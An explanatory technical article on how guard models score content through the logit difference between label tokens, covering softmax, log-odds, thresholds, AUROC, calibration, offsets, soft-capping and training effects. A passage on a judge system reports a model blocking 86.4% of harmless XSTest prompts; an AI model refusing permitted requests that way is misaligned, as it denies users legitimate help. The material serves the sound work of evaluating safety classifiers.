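# Logit difference as a measure of classifier confidence, and how to compare it across models

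## What is a logit difference, and how does it turn a language model into a classifier?

A logit difference is the difference between the scores that a language model computes for two possible next words. If those words are the two possible answers to a question, such as "unsafe" and "safe", the difference turns the model into a two-class classifier. The sign gives the classifier's answer, and the size measures how far the model's output leans towards that answer. People often read the size as confidence, which is only partly right.

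The main use is content moderation. A guard model is a language model that judges whether a chatbot system should allow or block a prompt or a response, and many guard models compute their score this way. Other yes/no judges do the same. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model answers "yes" or "no" about its own output and the logits of those words serve as the confidence. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, change one part of a network and measure how far the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer moves, often after normalising it.

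### Tokens, logits and softmax

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. Given the tokens so far, the model computes one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A logit is a raw score with no unit and no fixed range, and it can be negative.

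The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum S of all the exponentials:

p(token) = exp(logit of the token) / S

Suppose a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. When a chatbot writes, software picks a token from a distribution like this one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A classifier needs only one such distribution, at the position where the answer belongs.

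### How guard models compute their scores

A guard model's prompt contains a safety policy, the text to judge and an instruction to answer in a set format. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to begin its answer with "safe" or "unsafe". Each word is a single token in the model's tokenizer, so the probability of the first token gives the classifier score. If the answer is "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories, but this list doesn't affect the score.

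ShieldGemma, a family of guard models that Google built on Gemma 2, answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a text violates a stated principle, so "Yes" means block. According to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, the models are meant for a "scoring mode" that predicts the probability of "Yes" or "No" as the next token. The example code in Google's *shieldgemma-2b* repository runs the model once over the prompt, without generating any text. It then takes the logits of "Yes" and "No" at the last position, applies softmax to those two numbers alone and returns the probability of "Yes".

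Some guards use more than two tokens because a vocabulary usually contains several spellings of the same answer, with a capital or a leading space, and probability can spread across them. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes IBM's family of guards, adds up the probabilities of all the "Yes" variants among the 20 most likely tokens, does the same for "No", and compares the two sums. If "Yes" has probability 0.60, "yes" 0.20 and "No" 0.10, the two-token method gives a risk probability of 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.857, and the summed method gives 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.889. Two people can therefore report "the probability of yes" from the same model and get different numbers.

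The verdict also need not be the first token of the answer. According to IBM's documentation, Granite Guardian 3.3 puts its yes or no inside a pair of score tags, and in the optional thinking mode it writes out its reasoning first. Anyone who wants the logits must first find the label's position. Wang and Li (2025), who present their own guard model in *OpenGuardrails*, argue that a competitor, Qwen3Guard, cannot support adjustable thresholds because its answer begins with the fixed text "Safety:" instead of a label. Their argument holds only for the first token. A user with access to the logits can read them one step later, where the label appears, but would have to decide how to handle Qwen3Guard's additional "controversial" label.

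Some guards don't use label words. *HarmAug-Guard*, a small classifier with 435 million parameters, outputs two numbers, one for safe and one for unsafe. These are its logits, so the mathematics below applies unchanged. *PGuard* (2026) adds a separate classifier that scores the text at every token, with its own thresholds for each category of harm. SelfGrader, the method of Zhang and colleagues, prompts a model to grade how malicious a query is on a scale of digits. Its score is the average of the digits weighted by their probabilities, so a single logit difference does not describe it.

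### What the difference equals

Write b for the logit of the "blocked" label and a for the logit of the "allowed" label, whatever the actual words are. The margin, or logit difference, is

m = b − a

A positive margin means block. The two tokens have the probabilities exp(b) / S and exp(a) / S, with the same S under both. Divide one by the other and S drops out:

p(blocked) / p(allowed) = exp(b) / exp(a) = exp(b − a) = exp(m)

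Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives m = ln( p(blocked) / p(allowed) ). The ratio of the two token probabilities is called the odds, so the margin m is called the log-odds.

Most guards report a probability instead. They ignore every other token and rescale the two label probabilities so that they sum to one, a step known as renormalisation. Call the result for the "blocked" label q:

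q = exp(b) / (exp(b) + exp(a)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

The last step divides the top and the bottom by exp(b). Wang and Li score OpenGuardrails with this formula, and Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, apply its general form to every guard they test. Since q depends on m and on nothing else, the two carry the same information about an input. They differ in how they space it out:

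| Margin m | Odds of "blocked" to "allowed" | Renormalised probability q |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 to 20.1 | 0.047 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 to 1 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 20.1 to 1 | 0.953 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 22,026 to 1 | 0.99995 |

The step from a margin of 5 to a margin of 10 hardly shows in the probability, although the odds grow almost 150-fold.

Take a guard that gives "unsafe" a logit of 14.2 and "safe" a logit of 11.2. The margin is 3 and q is 0.953. Now add 100 to both logits. The margin is still 114.2 − 111.2 = 3, and q has not moved. The same holds for the full softmax over the vocabulary: a constant c added to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and the factor cancels. A logit of 14.2 on its own therefore carries no information about the verdict. (Adding 1 to the "unsafe" logit alone is another matter, since it raises the margin to 4. A constant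 that shifts every margin of a model in this way is an offset.)

Halving both logits does change the result. They become 7.1 and 5.6, the margin falls to 1.5, and q drops from 0.953 to 0.818, so the verdict is the same but the apparent confidence is much lower. Dividing all logits by a positive number T, called the temperature, turns m into m / T, and halving them is the case T = 2. A T above 1 shrinks margins and pulls q towards one half, while a T below 1 does the opposite. Temperature is best known as a setting that makes a chatbot's writing more or less random, but one can also fit T to labelled data so that the probabilities match observed frequencies.

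*ShieldGemma* (ShieldGemma Team, Google, 2024) defines its score with a formula that includes T and a second number, α, which it adds once to the numerator and twice to the denominator. The published results use T = 1 and α = 0, which reduces the formula to 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). If α were above zero, two inputs with equal margins could get different scores, because α has more effect when both labels have low probability.

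### Reading the margin from an API

Commercial models' APIs often return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the softmax outputs, instead of logits. The margin is the same when calculated from either. The logarithm of exp(b) / S is b − ln S and the logarithm of exp(a) / S is a − ln S, so subtracting the second from the first gives b − a.

In the example above, suppose ln S is 14.3. The API then returns 14.2 − 14.3 = −0.1 for "unsafe" and 11.2 − 14.3 = −3.1 for "safe". Their difference is 3, as before. These log-probabilities correspond to probabilities of 0.905 and 0.045, and rescaling the pair to sum to 1 gives 0.905 / 0.950 = 0.953 for "unsafe" again. The remaining 0.05 is the total probability of all other tokens, which is not part of the margin.

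Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, relied on the same cancellation when they used next-token log-probabilities to obtain ratings from 0 to 5. The OpenAI interfaces they used list only the 20 most likely tokens, so when an answer was missing, they assigned it the smallest log-probability on the list. If a guard's losing label is missing, the same substitution gives a lower bound on the size of the margin, because the missing token is at most as likely as the last one listed.

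### Thresholds, ROC curves and AUROC

A threshold turns the score into a decision. The obvious choice is m = 0, or q = 0.5, which blocks a text whenever "blocked" is the likelier label, but other thresholds are equally legitimate. Wang and Li give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as example settings for q, which correspond to margins of −0.85, 0 and 0.85 under m = ln(q / (1 − q)). A text with a margin of −0.5 has q = 0.38, so a guard blocks it at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. In practice, developers choose the threshold using labelled data. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which describes a guard for Bangla, sets a threshold of 0.43 on the probability of "unsafe" to balance missed cases against false alarms, with 0.35 as an alternative for users who want fewer missed cases.

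Two rates describe what a threshold does. Recall is the share of the inputs that deserve blocking that the guard does block. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks by mistake. Consider nine texts:

- Four deserve blocking, with margins 4.0, 2.5, 1.0 and −0.5.
- Five are harmless, with margins 1.5, −0.2, −2.0, −3.0 and −4.0.

At a threshold of 0, the guard catches three of the four bad texts and wrongly blocks one of the five harmless ones, so recall is 0.75 and the false-positive rate is 0.2. Raising the threshold to 2 brings the false-positive rate to zero, but recall falls to 0.5. Lowering it to −0.7 catches all four bad texts but raises the false-positive rate to 0.4. Each threshold, together with the two rates it produces, is an operating point.

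Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. For the nine texts, it rises from (0, 0) through (0, 0.5), (0.2, 0.75) and (0.4, 1) to (1, 1). A guard that returns only a word, without a score, gives a single point on this plot. *TWGuard* (2026) faces the same problem when plotting precision (the share of blocked inputs that should have been blocked) against recall, and derives a score from the log-probability of the first token to draw the curve.

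The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a random input that should be blocked scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. The four texts that should be blocked and the five harmless ones form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The texts at 4.0 and 2.5 each score higher than all five harmless ones, the text at 1.0 scores higher than four, and the text at −0.5 scores higher than three. The text that should be blocked therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring has an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

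AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. At a false-positive rate of 0.1, a service that handles a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly block 100,000 of them, so only the part of the ROC curve with low false-positive rates matters. *Granite Guardian* therefore reports recall at false-positive rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 as well as AUROC.

### Calibration, and why ranking is a separate matter

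Calibration requires q to be a true probability, though nothing so far has. A guard is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of 100 verdicts with confidence 0.9, about 90 should be right. Confidence here means the probability of the winning label, so it equals q for a "blocked" verdict and 1 − q for an "allowed" one.

Calibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of verdicts in its bin. Suppose 80 of 100 verdicts fall in a bin with average confidence 0.97, and 68 of them are right. The accuracy is 0.85, so the gap is 0.12. The other 20 fall in a bin with average confidence 0.65, and 12 are right, so the accuracy is 0.60 and the gap is 0.05. The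 ECE is 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 10.6%. The result depends somewhat on the bins, so careful researchers report them. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), for instance, uses 15 bins of equal width. When Liu and colleagues measured nine guards from 2023 and 2024, the best average ECE on prompts was 14.4%, which they regard as poor.

A classifier can rank texts well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. A guard that gives q = 0.65 to every unsafe text and 0.55 to every safe one has an AUROC of 1, and a threshold of 0.6 makes no mistakes. But its probabilities are badly calibrated, because texts at 0.55 are never unsafe and texts at 0.65 always are. A guard that gives q = 0.1 to every text, on traffic of which exactly 10% is unsafe, is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Its AUROC is 0.5, however, so it is useless for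 deciding which texts to block.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas calibration depends on their values. Dividing the nine margins above by a temperature of 2 leaves their order unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.85, but the q of the highest-scoring text falls from 0.982 to 0.881.

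## What does the difference between two label tokens leave out?

A margin of 1.10 means that the "blocked" label is three times as likely as the "allowed" label, but it does not show how likely either label is. If their probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20, the model will probably answer with one of the two. The margin is also 1.10 if the probabilities are 0.006 and 0.002, but then 99.2% of the probability lies on other tokens, and the model is far more likely to start a refusal or an explanation than to give a verdict.

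### Probability on other tokens

The two cases differ in coverage, the sum of the two label probabilities, which is 0.80 in the first and 0.008 in the second. Computing coverage requires S, the sum over the whole vocabulary, which cancels out of the margin. Code that applies softmax to the two label logits alone, as Google's ShieldGemma example does, never computes S. If an API returns log-probabilities, one can get coverage by exponentiating the two labels' values and adding the results.

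*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which examines how language models answer multiple-choice questions, uses both logits and probabilities for a similar reason. Logits can reveal parts of a network that lower an answer's logit, an effect that softmax may shrink to almost nothing. Probabilities show how the answer tokens compare with the rest of the vocabulary.

Label probabilities can become very small in models trained to follow instructions, because these models often begin their responses the same way. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B-it gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 on school maths problems, and its 20th most likely token about 0.0000003. The version without instruction training spread its probability much more widely. If someone prompts an instruction-trained model to act as a judge and its usual opening isn't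 a label, both labels may be among the very unlikely tokens. The ratio of their probabilities could still rank texts usefully, but this would need to be tested on labelled data. The risk is smaller for guards like Llama Guard, which are trained to begin with the label.

The two logits also leave out much of what the network has computed. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) trains small classifiers, called probes, on a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers pass on. On safety and sentiment benchmarks, the probes did better than methods that reuse only the output logits. Some probes have up to 35 million trainable parameters, so part of their advantage may come from the extra training.

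### The choice of label words

Summing the probabilities of spelling variants, as Granite Guardian does, has an equivalent on logits called log-sum-exp. If the spellings of the "blocked" label have logits b₁, b₂ and so on, their combined score is

B = ln( exp(b₁) + exp(b₂) + … )

The same formula gives A for the "allowed" label, and the margin is B − A. Adding the logits themselves would be wrong because it multiplies the probabilities.

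Which spellings we count can reverse the verdict. Suppose "unsafe" has probability 0.25, "Unsafe" 0.30 and "safe" 0.40. Comparing only the lower-case words gives ln(0.25 / 0.40) = −0.47, so the guard allows the text. Counting both spellings of "unsafe" gives ln(0.55 / 0.40) = 0.32, so the guard blocks it. Combining n spellings raises a label's score above that of its most likely spelling by at most ln n, which is 0.69 for two spellings and 1.39 for four. So if we compare only the most likely spelling of each label, leaving out the others can change the verdict only when the margin is fairly small.

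Some tokenizers split a label into pieces. If "unsafe" becomes "un" and "safe", its probability is that of "un" times that of "safe" given "un", and computing the second factor takes another run of the model. Suppose the factors are 0.50 and 0.80, and the one-token label "safe" has probability 0.45. Using only the first piece gives a margin of ln(0.50 / 0.45) = 0.11, so the classifier blocks the input. The whole word has probability 0.40, which gives a margin of −0.12, so the classifier should allow it. The first piece's probability is 0.10 higher because it includes other words that start with "un", such as "unclear".

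The system in *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) checks at startup for labels that split into several tokens. Its method, ProbeLogits, uses an ordinary language model to judge an AI agent's proposed actions, such as reading a file. It subtracts the logit of "Safe" from the logit of "Dangerous", or uses "Yes" and "No" instead. If no suitable pair consists of single tokens, the system does not run.

Son tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and concluded that the choice of label words matters more than the choice of model. The published results only partly support this. With "Yes" and "No" as labels, all three models blocked 98% to 99% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a set of attack prompts, excluding copyright cases. With the same labels on XSTest, which tests for needless refusals, Llama 3 8B blocked 51.6% of the harmless prompts and Qwen2.5-7B blocked 86.4%. This gap of 35 percentage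 points is a large effect of the model. The labels "Safe" and "Dangerous" did well with Llama 3 on ToxicChat, matching the specialised Llama Guard 3, but that is a different benchmark, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the words.

### The offset before any content

A guard can be biased towards one label before it has any text to judge. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving six guards first a single space and then the single word "unsafe" as the user's prompt. The table shows the probabilities of "safe" they measured and the corresponding margins.

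| Guard | "Safe" for a space | Margin | "Safe" for the word "unsafe" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 75.5% | −1.13 | 18.2% | 1.50 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 98.9% | −4.50 | 83.5% | −1.62 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 90.5% | −2.25 | 53.1% | −0.12 |
| Aegis-Guard-D | 29.4% | 0.88 | 9.5% | 2.25 |
| Aegis-Guard-P | 53.1% | −0.12 | 16.5% | 1.62 |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | −5.29 | 92.0% | −2.44 |

The guards' margins for the same blank input span more than six units. Liu and colleagues stress how easily one word can make a guard predict "unsafe". The word raised every guard's margin by 1.4 to 2.9, but only Llama-Guard and Aegis-Guard-P changed their verdict. WildGuard's margin rose more than either of theirs but stayed far below zero because it started so low.

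Contextual calibration tries to remove this lean. It divides each label's probability by the probability that the same label receives for a content-free input, such as a space or "N/A", and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Write m₀ for the margin on the content-free input. Dividing both probabilities in this way divides the odds exp(m) by exp(m₀), so the corrected margin is

m − m₀

The method subtracts an offset from the margin. If Llama-Guard2 gives a text a 10% probability of "unsafe", the margin is −2.20. Subtracting an offset of −4.50 raises the margin to 2.30, which is a 91% probability.

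This correction is right only if a fair guard would be undecided about a blank input. But a blank message is harmless, so a guard that calls it "safe" with 99.5% probability may be correct. After the correction, with a threshold of zero, WildGuard would block every text it had given more than a 0.5% probability of "unsafe". On prompts, the method improved average calibration for the other five guards but made WildGuard's worse.

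Contextual calibration also assumes that the offset is the same for every input. Liu and colleagues found evidence against this when they used guards to classify a chatbot's response instead of the user's prompt. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replaced every response with a space. Llama-Guard3 gave these blank responses an average 62.9% probability of "safe" after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. When the prompt was blank too, the probability was 98.8%. The response was the same in all three cases, so the guard's output depended partly on the prompt, and no single m₀ could correct all three.

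Other inputs can be used to estimate the offset. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) uses 500 pairs of random token sequences to measure how safety training changes a model's output regardless of the input. The training raised the logits of negative tokens much more than those of other tokens, even when responses beginning with negative tokens were removed from the training data. If "No" were among the raised tokens, a judge model answering "Is this harmful?" would lean towards allowing everything.

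ProbeLogits measures its offset once per model, on seven null inputs. On Son's set of 260 prompts about operating-system actions, subtracting the offset raised accuracy from 64.8% to 87.1%. Moving the threshold by the same amount would have given the same classifications, so the gain doesn't mean the model ranked the prompts better.

Batch calibration estimates the offset from the average output on a batch of real, unlabelled texts. This estimate can be wrong when the batch really is mostly harmful or mostly harmless. If a guard's average probability of "unsafe" is 0.90 because most of the texts are unsafe, the method subtracts ln 9 = 2.20 from every margin. A text with a probability of 0.85 then drops from a margin of 1.73 to −0.46, and the guard labels it safe.

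*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether the offset can be predicted from how common the label words are. It mainly used diffusion language models, which fill in blanks across a text instead of writing from left to right. In the 14 cases where one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, the models' bias favoured the more common word only 7 times, no better than chance. The bias also persisted when the label words had equal numbers of tokens. The offset should therefore be measured on the model in question.

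### When the written verdict differs

The margin at the first token may disagree with the verdict the model goes on to write if the model opens with something other than a label or reasons before it answers, or if the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The two always agree when a label is the most likely token, the software always picks the most likely token, and the verdict is that one word.

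Researchers first studied the problem on multiple-choice questions, where a common shortcut is to take the letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared this shortcut with the text that instruction-tuned models wrote and found that it badly misrepresented their answers. The shortcut was also more sensitive to prompt format than the written answers were. The paper especially cautions against using it on sensitive topics, where models often refuse to answer, and moderation deals largely with such topics. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers held up better than first-token ones when the questions were altered. The two were similarly robust only when they matched, which happened with just one of the models tested, Mistral. Both papers tested general models from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't carry over directly to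 guards trained to begin with a label.

A newer test, in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, supports the same conclusion for models that work out an answer as they write. It forced models to begin with each of their 20 most likely first tokens and then let them finish. For Gemma4-31B-it, the share of correct answers hardly changed from the most likely token to the twentieth, although the token's probability fell more than a million-fold. These tokens began maths solutions rather than stating verdicts, but the result suggests that their probabilities mostly reflected habits of phrasing, and so are a poor guide to a verdict the model has yet to reason its way to.

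Reading the margin later, where the label appears, solves this, but the margin then depends on the text before the label. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) describes repeated requests to score the same research article from one to four stars. In one run, ChatGPT gave 90% to three stars and 10% to four, and in another, with slightly different formatting, it gave 82% and 18%. The margins between the two scores are 2.20 and 1.52. A few responses used another format, and one opening led to no score, so software that looks for the label in a fixed place will sometimes fail to find it.

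Reasoning could cause larger swings. Suppose a guard reasons about a text twice and ends with q = 0.99 the first time and 0.02 the second. The margins are 4.6 and −3.9, and each looks decisive. Averaging q over the two runs gives 0.505, which is a better estimate of how often the guard would block the text, but this takes longer. In Son's measurements, reading one pair of logits took 332 to 556 milliseconds, depending on the model, while Llama Guard 3 took 851 to 1,142 milliseconds to write its verdict. Anyone who uses the faster method can check it by comparing the sign of the margin with the written verdict on a sample of texts.

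### Preference between labels is not severity

A margin compares two labels under one policy prompt. Suppose the policy bans all insults as well as help with making poisons. "You are an idiot" is plainly an insult and might get a margin of 8. A vague chemistry question whose answer could help a poisoner might get a margin of 1, because it is unclear whether the policy covers it. The chemistry question has the smaller margin even though it could do far more harm. If the operator then removes insults from the policy, the margin for "You are an idiot" should turn negative, although the text is just as rude.

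SelfGrader is designed to measure severity directly by asking the model for a digit from 0 to 9. Zhang and colleagues argue for digits because they form a closed set with a natural order, while no list of safety words can be complete. Their prompt includes graded example queries, chosen to cover different kinds and degrees of harm. If "7" has probability 0.5, "8" has 0.3 and "2" has 0.2, the weighted average is 3.5 + 2.4 + 0.4 = 6.3.

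The model also rates how benign the query is, in response to a second prompt. The method subtracts this rating from 9 and averages the result with the first score. With a benignness score of 1.7, the final score is (6.3 + 7.3) / 2 = 6.8. This protects against a general bias towards high digits. If the model graded everything one point too high, the first score would rise by one, the reversed score would fall by one, and the average would stay the same.

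An average of digits loses information too. A model that puts half its probability on 1 ("harmless") and half on 9 ("grave") gets a score of 5, the same as a model that puts all its probability on 5 ("moderate"). The scale also depends on the examples in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the score can be from the ideal grade under the operator's safety rules, provided the examples specify those rules well enough. One term in that limit is nine times the model's approximation error, so an error of 0.1 alone allows the score to be off by 0.9 points.

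## Why do models produce logit differences of different sizes?

Two guard models can both classify a text as unsafe, one with a logit difference of 3 and the other with a logit difference of 12. The second model isn't necessarily more reliable, because the size of a model's logit difference depends heavily on the last few operations in its network and on how its developers trained it.

### From the hidden state to the margin

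At the position where the answer belongs, the network's last layer produces a hidden state, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. A final normalisation step rescales this list to a standard magnitude, giving a vector h. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector w, a list of learned weights of the same length. The model computes a token's logit as the dot product of h and w, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. Some models also add a constant for each token, called an output bias.

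Subtracting the logit of the "allowed" label from that of the "blocked" label gives

m = (w_blocked − w_allowed) · h + (b_blocked − b_allowed)

where the b terms are the output biases, if the model has any. Write d for the difference between the two output vectors. It is the same for every input, so the margin measures how far h extends in one fixed direction.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) checked this algebra using pairs of sentences with opposite answers, such as a film review that continues with "terrible" or "great". For each pair, they calculated the direction in which changing the state just before the final normalisation would move the logit difference fastest. In the thirteen models whose logits have no cap (explained below), these directions were almost identical across pairs. Averaging them, after allowing for which answer was which, preserved at least 99.96%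 of their length. The small loss comes from the final normalisation, which treats each state slightly differently.

Many current models use a form of normalisation called RMSNorm, including the models in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). It divides each number in the state x by the root mean square of all n numbers, then multiplies it by a learned gain g:

hᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / rms(x), where rms(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n)

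For example, a state with two numbers, 3 and 1, has a root mean square of √5, or 2.24, so the normalised numbers are 1.34 and 0.45. If both gains are 1 and d is (1, −1), the margin is 1.34 − 0.45 = 0.89. With gains of 3, it would be 2.68. Multiplying the original state by ten doesn't change the margin, because the root mean square also grows tenfold.

The dot product also has a geometric form. If |d| and |h| are the lengths of the two lists, viewed as arrows, and θ is the angle between them, then without a bias

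m = |d| · |h| · cos θ

If h has 4,096 numbers and all the gains are 1, RMSNorm gives h a length of √4,096 = 64 on every input. If |d| is 0.5 and cos θ is 0.1, the margin is 64 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 3.2. The margin can't exceed 32 on any input, because cos θ is at most 1. Doubling all the gains or doubling the length of both output vectors would double the margin to 6.4 without changing the angle.

The length of d also depends on how similar the two output vectors are. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.875 between them differ by a vector of length 0.5. If they were at right angles, the difference would have length 1.41, and the same cos θ of 0.1 would give a margin of 9.1 instead of 3.2. So even within one model, switching the labels from "unsafe" and "safe" to "Yes" and "No" can change the typical size of the margin.

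We can't compare two models' output scales by comparing the lengths of their output vectors, because halving every gain and doubling every output vector leaves all the logits unchanged. The gains can also differ from one entry to the next, in which case they change an output vector's effective direction as well as its scale.

An output bias adds a fixed offset to the logit difference. LayerNorm, an older form of normalisation, can create another because it often adds a learned constant to each entry of the state after scaling. The dot product of d with those constants is the same for every input.

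### Fixed multipliers

Some models multiply or divide all their logits by a fixed number after the dot product. For Cohere's Command R family, Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives a default multiplier of 0.0625 and a state of 8,192 numbers. A smaller Cohere model with 4,096 numbers in its state has a multiplier of 0.125, and a larger one with 12,288 has 0.833. The multiplier equals 512 divided by the size of the state for the first two models, but not for the largest.

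IBM's Granite models divide their logits by a fixed number. Granite 3.1 8B has a state of 4,096 numbers and divides by 16. Other models with the Granite architecture have states of 2,048 and 2,304 numbers and divide by 8 and 9, respectively. All three divisors equal the size of the state divided by 256.

If the division is in place during training, Granite's other weights can adapt to it, so these settings don't mean that its margins are one sixteenth the size of another model's. A margin of 3 requires a dot product of 48, which training can produce. Standard software applies the multiplier before it returns the logits, so the multiplier matters most to someone who calculates logits by hand from the hidden state and the output vectors. Leaving out the division would turn that margin of 3 into 48, and a probability of 0.953 into near certainty.

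### Soft-capping

A soft cap limits how large any logit can become. The final cap in Google's Gemma 2 replaces each raw logit z with

30 · tanh(z / 30)

Tanh is nearly linear around zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so small logits pass through almost unchanged and all logits stay between −30 and 30. ShieldGemma is a Gemma 2 model, so it has the same cap.

Later versions use the cap differently. A published configuration for Gemma 4 sets the final cap to 30, although the architecture section of Google DeepMind's report describes the normalisation without mentioning a cap. At least one published model with the Gemma 3 architecture also has a final cap of 30, with the separate cap on attention scores switched off. Users can't tell from the family name alone whether a model has a final cap, but they can check the "final_logit_softcapping" setting in its configuration file.

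The capped logit difference depends on the raw logits themselves, not only on the difference between them. Suppose that for one text, "unsafe" has a raw logit of 40 and "safe" has 20. The cap turns these into 26.1 and 17.5, so the difference falls from 20 to 8.6. For another text, the raw logits are 20 and 0, so the raw difference is also 20. The capped logits are 17.5 and 0, which gives a difference of 17.5.

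A constant added to both logits before the cap no longer cancels. For example, raw logits of 40 and 20 are 20 and 0 with 20 added to each, but the two pairs have different margins after the cap. The cap can also change which pair has the larger margin. Raw logits of 10 and 0 have a smaller margin than 40 and 20 before the cap (10 versus 20) but a larger one after it (9.6 versus 8.6). The cap can't change a decision made by thresholding the margin at zero, because the larger raw logit stays larger.

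How much the cap shrinks logit differences depends on the size of the raw label logits. The cap's slope at a raw logit z is 1 − tanh²(z / 30), which is 1 at zero, 0.66 at 20 and 0.24 at 40. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the raw label logits in Gemma 2 had a median size of 1.4 times the cap, or 42. At that point, raising a raw logit by one unit raises the capped logit by only about 0.22, so the cap clearly compressed typical label logits as well as rare extremes. Their tasks covered grammar, facts and sentiment, and a guard's logits could differ in size.

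They also ran Gemma 2 with and without the cap, keeping the weights and inputs the same. With the cap, a straight-line estimate of how far the margin would move between two inputs had a median error of about 6%. Without it, the error was about 3%, within the range for the other large model families.

### A scale that varies by input

RMSNorm divides the state by its root mean square, so the same content can yield different logit differences depending on what else the state contains. Before normalisation, the state has one part that contributes directly to the logits and another that doesn't. The second part still increases the root mean square, so the first part is smaller after division.

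Suppose the margin is 6 when the second part is zero. If the second part grows until it is as long as the first, the whole state becomes √2 times as long and the margin falls to 4.2. If the second part becomes √3 times as long as the first, the state doubles in length and the margin falls to 3. Every other logit difference shrinks in the same proportion, so doubling the state's length this way has the same effect as applying a temperature of 2 to this input only.

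In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues described neurons that change a model's confidence through the final normalisation, and called them entropy neurons. These neurons have large output weights but hardly affect any token's logit directly, because they write mostly in directions nearly orthogonal to the output vectors. They also described token frequency neurons, which move the output towards or away from the general frequencies of words. If one label word is more common than the other, a token frequency neuron can also shift the margin between them.

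For a guard, this means that temperature can be partly built into the network and can differ between inputs, such as a short question and a long story. A single correction factor for the whole model can't remove this variation. Its size in current guard models is an open question, which one could test by recording rms(x) alongside the margin.

The final normalisation can also make logits respond unevenly to changes in a state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz took the midpoint between two states of Gemma 2, the raw label logits at the midpoint were typically about 1.3 units further from zero than the average of their values at the two states. This happens because the midpoint of two vectors of equal length that point in different directions is shorter than either vector, so normalisation stretches it more.

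### Why training keeps raising the logits

Developers usually train guards with cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. With two labels and a margin m in favor of the correct one, the loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)). This shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. It is 0.693 at a margin of 0, 0.127 at 2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10.

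Suppose a guard classifies every training text correctly, which means the data is separable. Doubling every margin still lowers the loss on every text, and doubling again lowers it further. No finite scale minimizes the loss, so training keeps scaling up the logits for as long as it continues.

The slope of the loss at margin m is about exp(−m) in size, so the push towards a larger margin weakens quickly as the margin grows. If training could adjust the margin directly, the margin would grow roughly as the natural logarithm of the number of steps, and training ten times as long would add ln 10, or about 2.3. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when a linear classifier is trained by gradient descent on separable data, the direction of its weights settles while their length grows logarithmically. Deep networks are more complicated, but the tendency is similar. *What Does the Weight Norm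 Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which training with cross-entropy and no regularisation led to uncontrolled logit growth.

Two guards that make exactly the same errors can thus have different margins because one trained for longer.

Ordinary text behaves differently because the same opening words can have many continuations, so it isn't separable. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri, 2026) states that each logit ideally equals the logarithm of the token's true probability in that context, plus a constant shared by all tokens. If "tea" follows some phrase three times as often as "coffee", the ideal margin between them is ln 3, or about 1.10, and raising it further would increase the loss.

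Conflicting labels set a similar limit for guard models. If annotators mark 98% of a certain kind of text as unsafe and 2% as safe, the ideal margin is ln(0.98 / 0.02) = 3.9. But a large network that sees the same texts many times can memorise which ones were marked safe. The training data then become separable in practice, so the margins can keep growing.

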